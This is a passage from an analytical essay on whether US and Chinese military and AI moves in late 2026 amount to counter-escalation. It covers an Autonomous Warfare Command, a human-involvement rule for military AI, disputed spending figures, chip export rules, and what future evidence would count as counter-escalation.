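A smaller announcement fits the question better. On 30 September, five days after the Washington summit ended, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the military's use of AI and drones. Frudd's account doesn't give its cost. Planning must have begun before the summit, but a Chinese observer would have learned of the command just after China agreed to discuss AI risks. The September understanding doesn't forbid such a command, and the command can comply with the rule Bessent described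 in November if people approve its major operations.

### How each side reads the other

Bessent told CNBC that the understanding and the race were two very different matters, that the United States had to stay ahead, and that the rule on human involvement had nothing to do with competition. This is correct as far as the rule's wording goes.

The race could still weaken the rule in practice. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's army wants AI to speed up its decisions so it can act faster than its opponents. He warned that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to depend on the machine's recommendations. An officer who must approve 60 targets an hour has a minute for each. If competition with a faster rival raises that to 600, he has six seconds for each and will approve nearly everything. Both armies could then say that a human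 was involved in every decision, but the promise would have lost most of its value.

American officials also describe Chinese AI as a threat in itself. Bessent blamed Chinese models for AI-based attacks and said the best defence was for American laboratories to stay at the frontier. He described American progress as defensive and Chinese progress as dangerous, the same pattern as in the survey experiments. On the same day, Trump announced "joint guardrails" with China and told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins". A Chinese official who took that remark literally would have to see the American lead as a danger to China, whatever the guardrails were.

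Some American analysts expect little from any agreement with Beijing. The National Institute for Public Policy, which is sceptical of arms control, would probably dismiss a rule that nobody can verify. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said at a panel reported by VOA that the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most that relations allow, because China is near enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up. But he thought talks could help both governments understand the risks and build some confidence.

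The clearest Chinese statements on military spending predate the understandings. In June a defence ministry spokesman, Zhang Xiaogang, called China's spending "reasonable, moderate and restrained" and said it had stayed below 1.5 percent of national income for years, according to Xinhua's *Chinese military spokesperson slams Japan over defense spending smears* (2026). He was responding to Japan's defence minister, who had questioned whether China's figures were transparent. Zhang said Japan's own defence budget had risen rapidly for 14 years in a row to 2 percent of national income, and accused Japan of remilitarising.

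Measuring military spending as a share of national income suits China. A country whose economy doubles can double its military budget without changing the percentage, but its neighbours will still see a budget twice as large. By the same measure, US spending already looks excessive to Beijing, even without a further increase. Zhang's answer also shows that the ministry is willing to treat a rival's rising budget as evidence of bad intentions, at least when the rival is Japan.

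China does not appear to have replied officially to Trump's $4 trillion claim by 4 December. Sputnik's *特朗普：中国军费创新高，美国会两院须批准1.5万亿美元军事预算* (2026), a Russian state agency's report for Chinese readers, covers Trump's post and then adds an older remark by a Chinese defence ministry spokesman. He reasoned as governments in the spiral model typically do, saying that China's military budget served only to protect its sovereignty, security and development, and that the stronger its army became, the safer world peace would be.

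Officials in Beijing knew their own budget, so if they did study Trump's figure, they could see that the figure was far too high. They might have concluded that the Americans were badly misinformed, and so more frightened than they needed to be, or that Trump was exaggerating to win a vote. They could reach either conclusion without thinking that the United States planned to attack. But people can come to believe an exaggeration meant to win funding, as many did in the Soviet germ weapons programme.

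### A hostile reading that concerned chips

Beijing did react strongly to a non-military American measure in November. On 16 November the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in foreign data centres that Chinese companies could rent. This followed allegations that Chinese intelligence had targeted the head of the chipmaker Nvidia. Chinese officials called the allegations baseless.

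China's foreign ministry called the rules a typical case of economic coercion, according to CNN's *トランプ氏と習氏、AI分野での協力誇示 それでも突きつけられる厳しい現実*. The day before Xi welcomed Trump at the airport, the commerce ministry warned that China would take countermeasures if the United States persisted. He Weiwen, of a Beijing think tank, told Global Times that Washington needed to deal with the "negative factors" it had introduced.

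Restricting a rival's chips isn't a buildup, because it weakens the other side without adding to one's own forces. But the episode shows that Chinese ministries can object to an American policy plainly and within two days. No comparable objection to the defence request or the new command has come to light, which suggests that neither alarmed them as much, at least in public.

The summit also went ahead as planned despite the quarrel over chips. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* describes a brief hug and warm speeches. Trump told Xi that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". The remark was friendly, but it was a poor guarantee because it implied that good relations depended on both men staying in office.

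### Which links are documented

The record from September to early December documents few of the three links between a buildup and counter-escalation.

| Action | Noticed? | Read as hostile? | Answered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US defence request, April | Almost certainly, since it was public | No official Chinese statement known | No answer documented |
| US Autonomous Warfare Command, 30 September | Almost certainly, since it was public | No official Chinese statement known | No answer documented |
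| Chinese military spending | Yes, by Trump, with an inflated figure | Probably, since he gave it as a reason to arm | No, because the American request came months before he cited it |
| US chip rules, 16 November (not a buildup) | Yes | Yes | Threatened |

The row on Chinese spending looks most like an arms race, and Trump's post adds to that impression, but the post doesn't show that China's spending prompted the $1.5 trillion request. The administration had chosen that figure by April, eight months before he wrote the post to try to rescue a stalled budget. China's spending could have influenced the original request, as it has influenced American planning for years, but a researcher would need the Pentagon's internal reasoning from before April to show that.

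China's silence is also weak evidence of calm. Xi was preparing to host Trump and wanted to preserve a trade truce, so his officials had good reason to keep any alarm about American forces to themselves, as Soviet leaders may have done in 1963. And ten weeks is a very short time for a military response, which can take years to show up in a budget.

### What would count as counter-escalation

Several future events would be better evidence that one side was answering the other's buildup:

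- China creates its own command for autonomous weapons, and its officials or military journals cite the American one as a reason.
- China raises its 2027 defence budget noticeably faster than in recent years, and speeches or planning papers connect the rise to American decisions made after September.
- Congress approves money for a specific AI or cyber programme in answer to a Chinese programme that began after September.
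- Either government stops attending the dialogue or refuses to use the incident channel, and blames the other's military spending.
- Either army lets AI start a major operation with no human involved, and defends this by pointing to the other's forces.

Each of these events could happen for another reason, so each needs evidence of motive. China might create such a command because it had planned to for years, and Congress might fund a cyber programme because of Iran. Without evidence of motive, the supposed response would at least have to come after the buildup, with enough time in between for officials to have decided on it.

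Some likely Chinese moves shouldn't count as counter-escalation. China dominates the supply of rare earths, the metals that many high-technology industries need, and CNN cites an estimate that Chinese rare earth exports to the United States remain about 75 percent below their level before China restricted them. If China tightened those controls after the November chip rules, it would be retaliating in a trade dispute. More spending on Chinese chip factories would be ambiguous, since China was already trying to replace American chips. According to The Straits Times, Bessent said this was why Chinese companies were ordering so few of Nvidia's H200s, the most advanced chips they could still buy under licence.

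Trump and Xi expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, and their trade truce runs until 10 January 2027. A breakdown in trade talks could end the AI dialogue even if neither government cared about the other's military budget, so anyone looking for counter-escalation would have to separate the trade dispute from any dispute over military spending. China usually announces its defence budget in March. The 2027 budget will be its first since the understandings, though earlier commitments will account for much of it.
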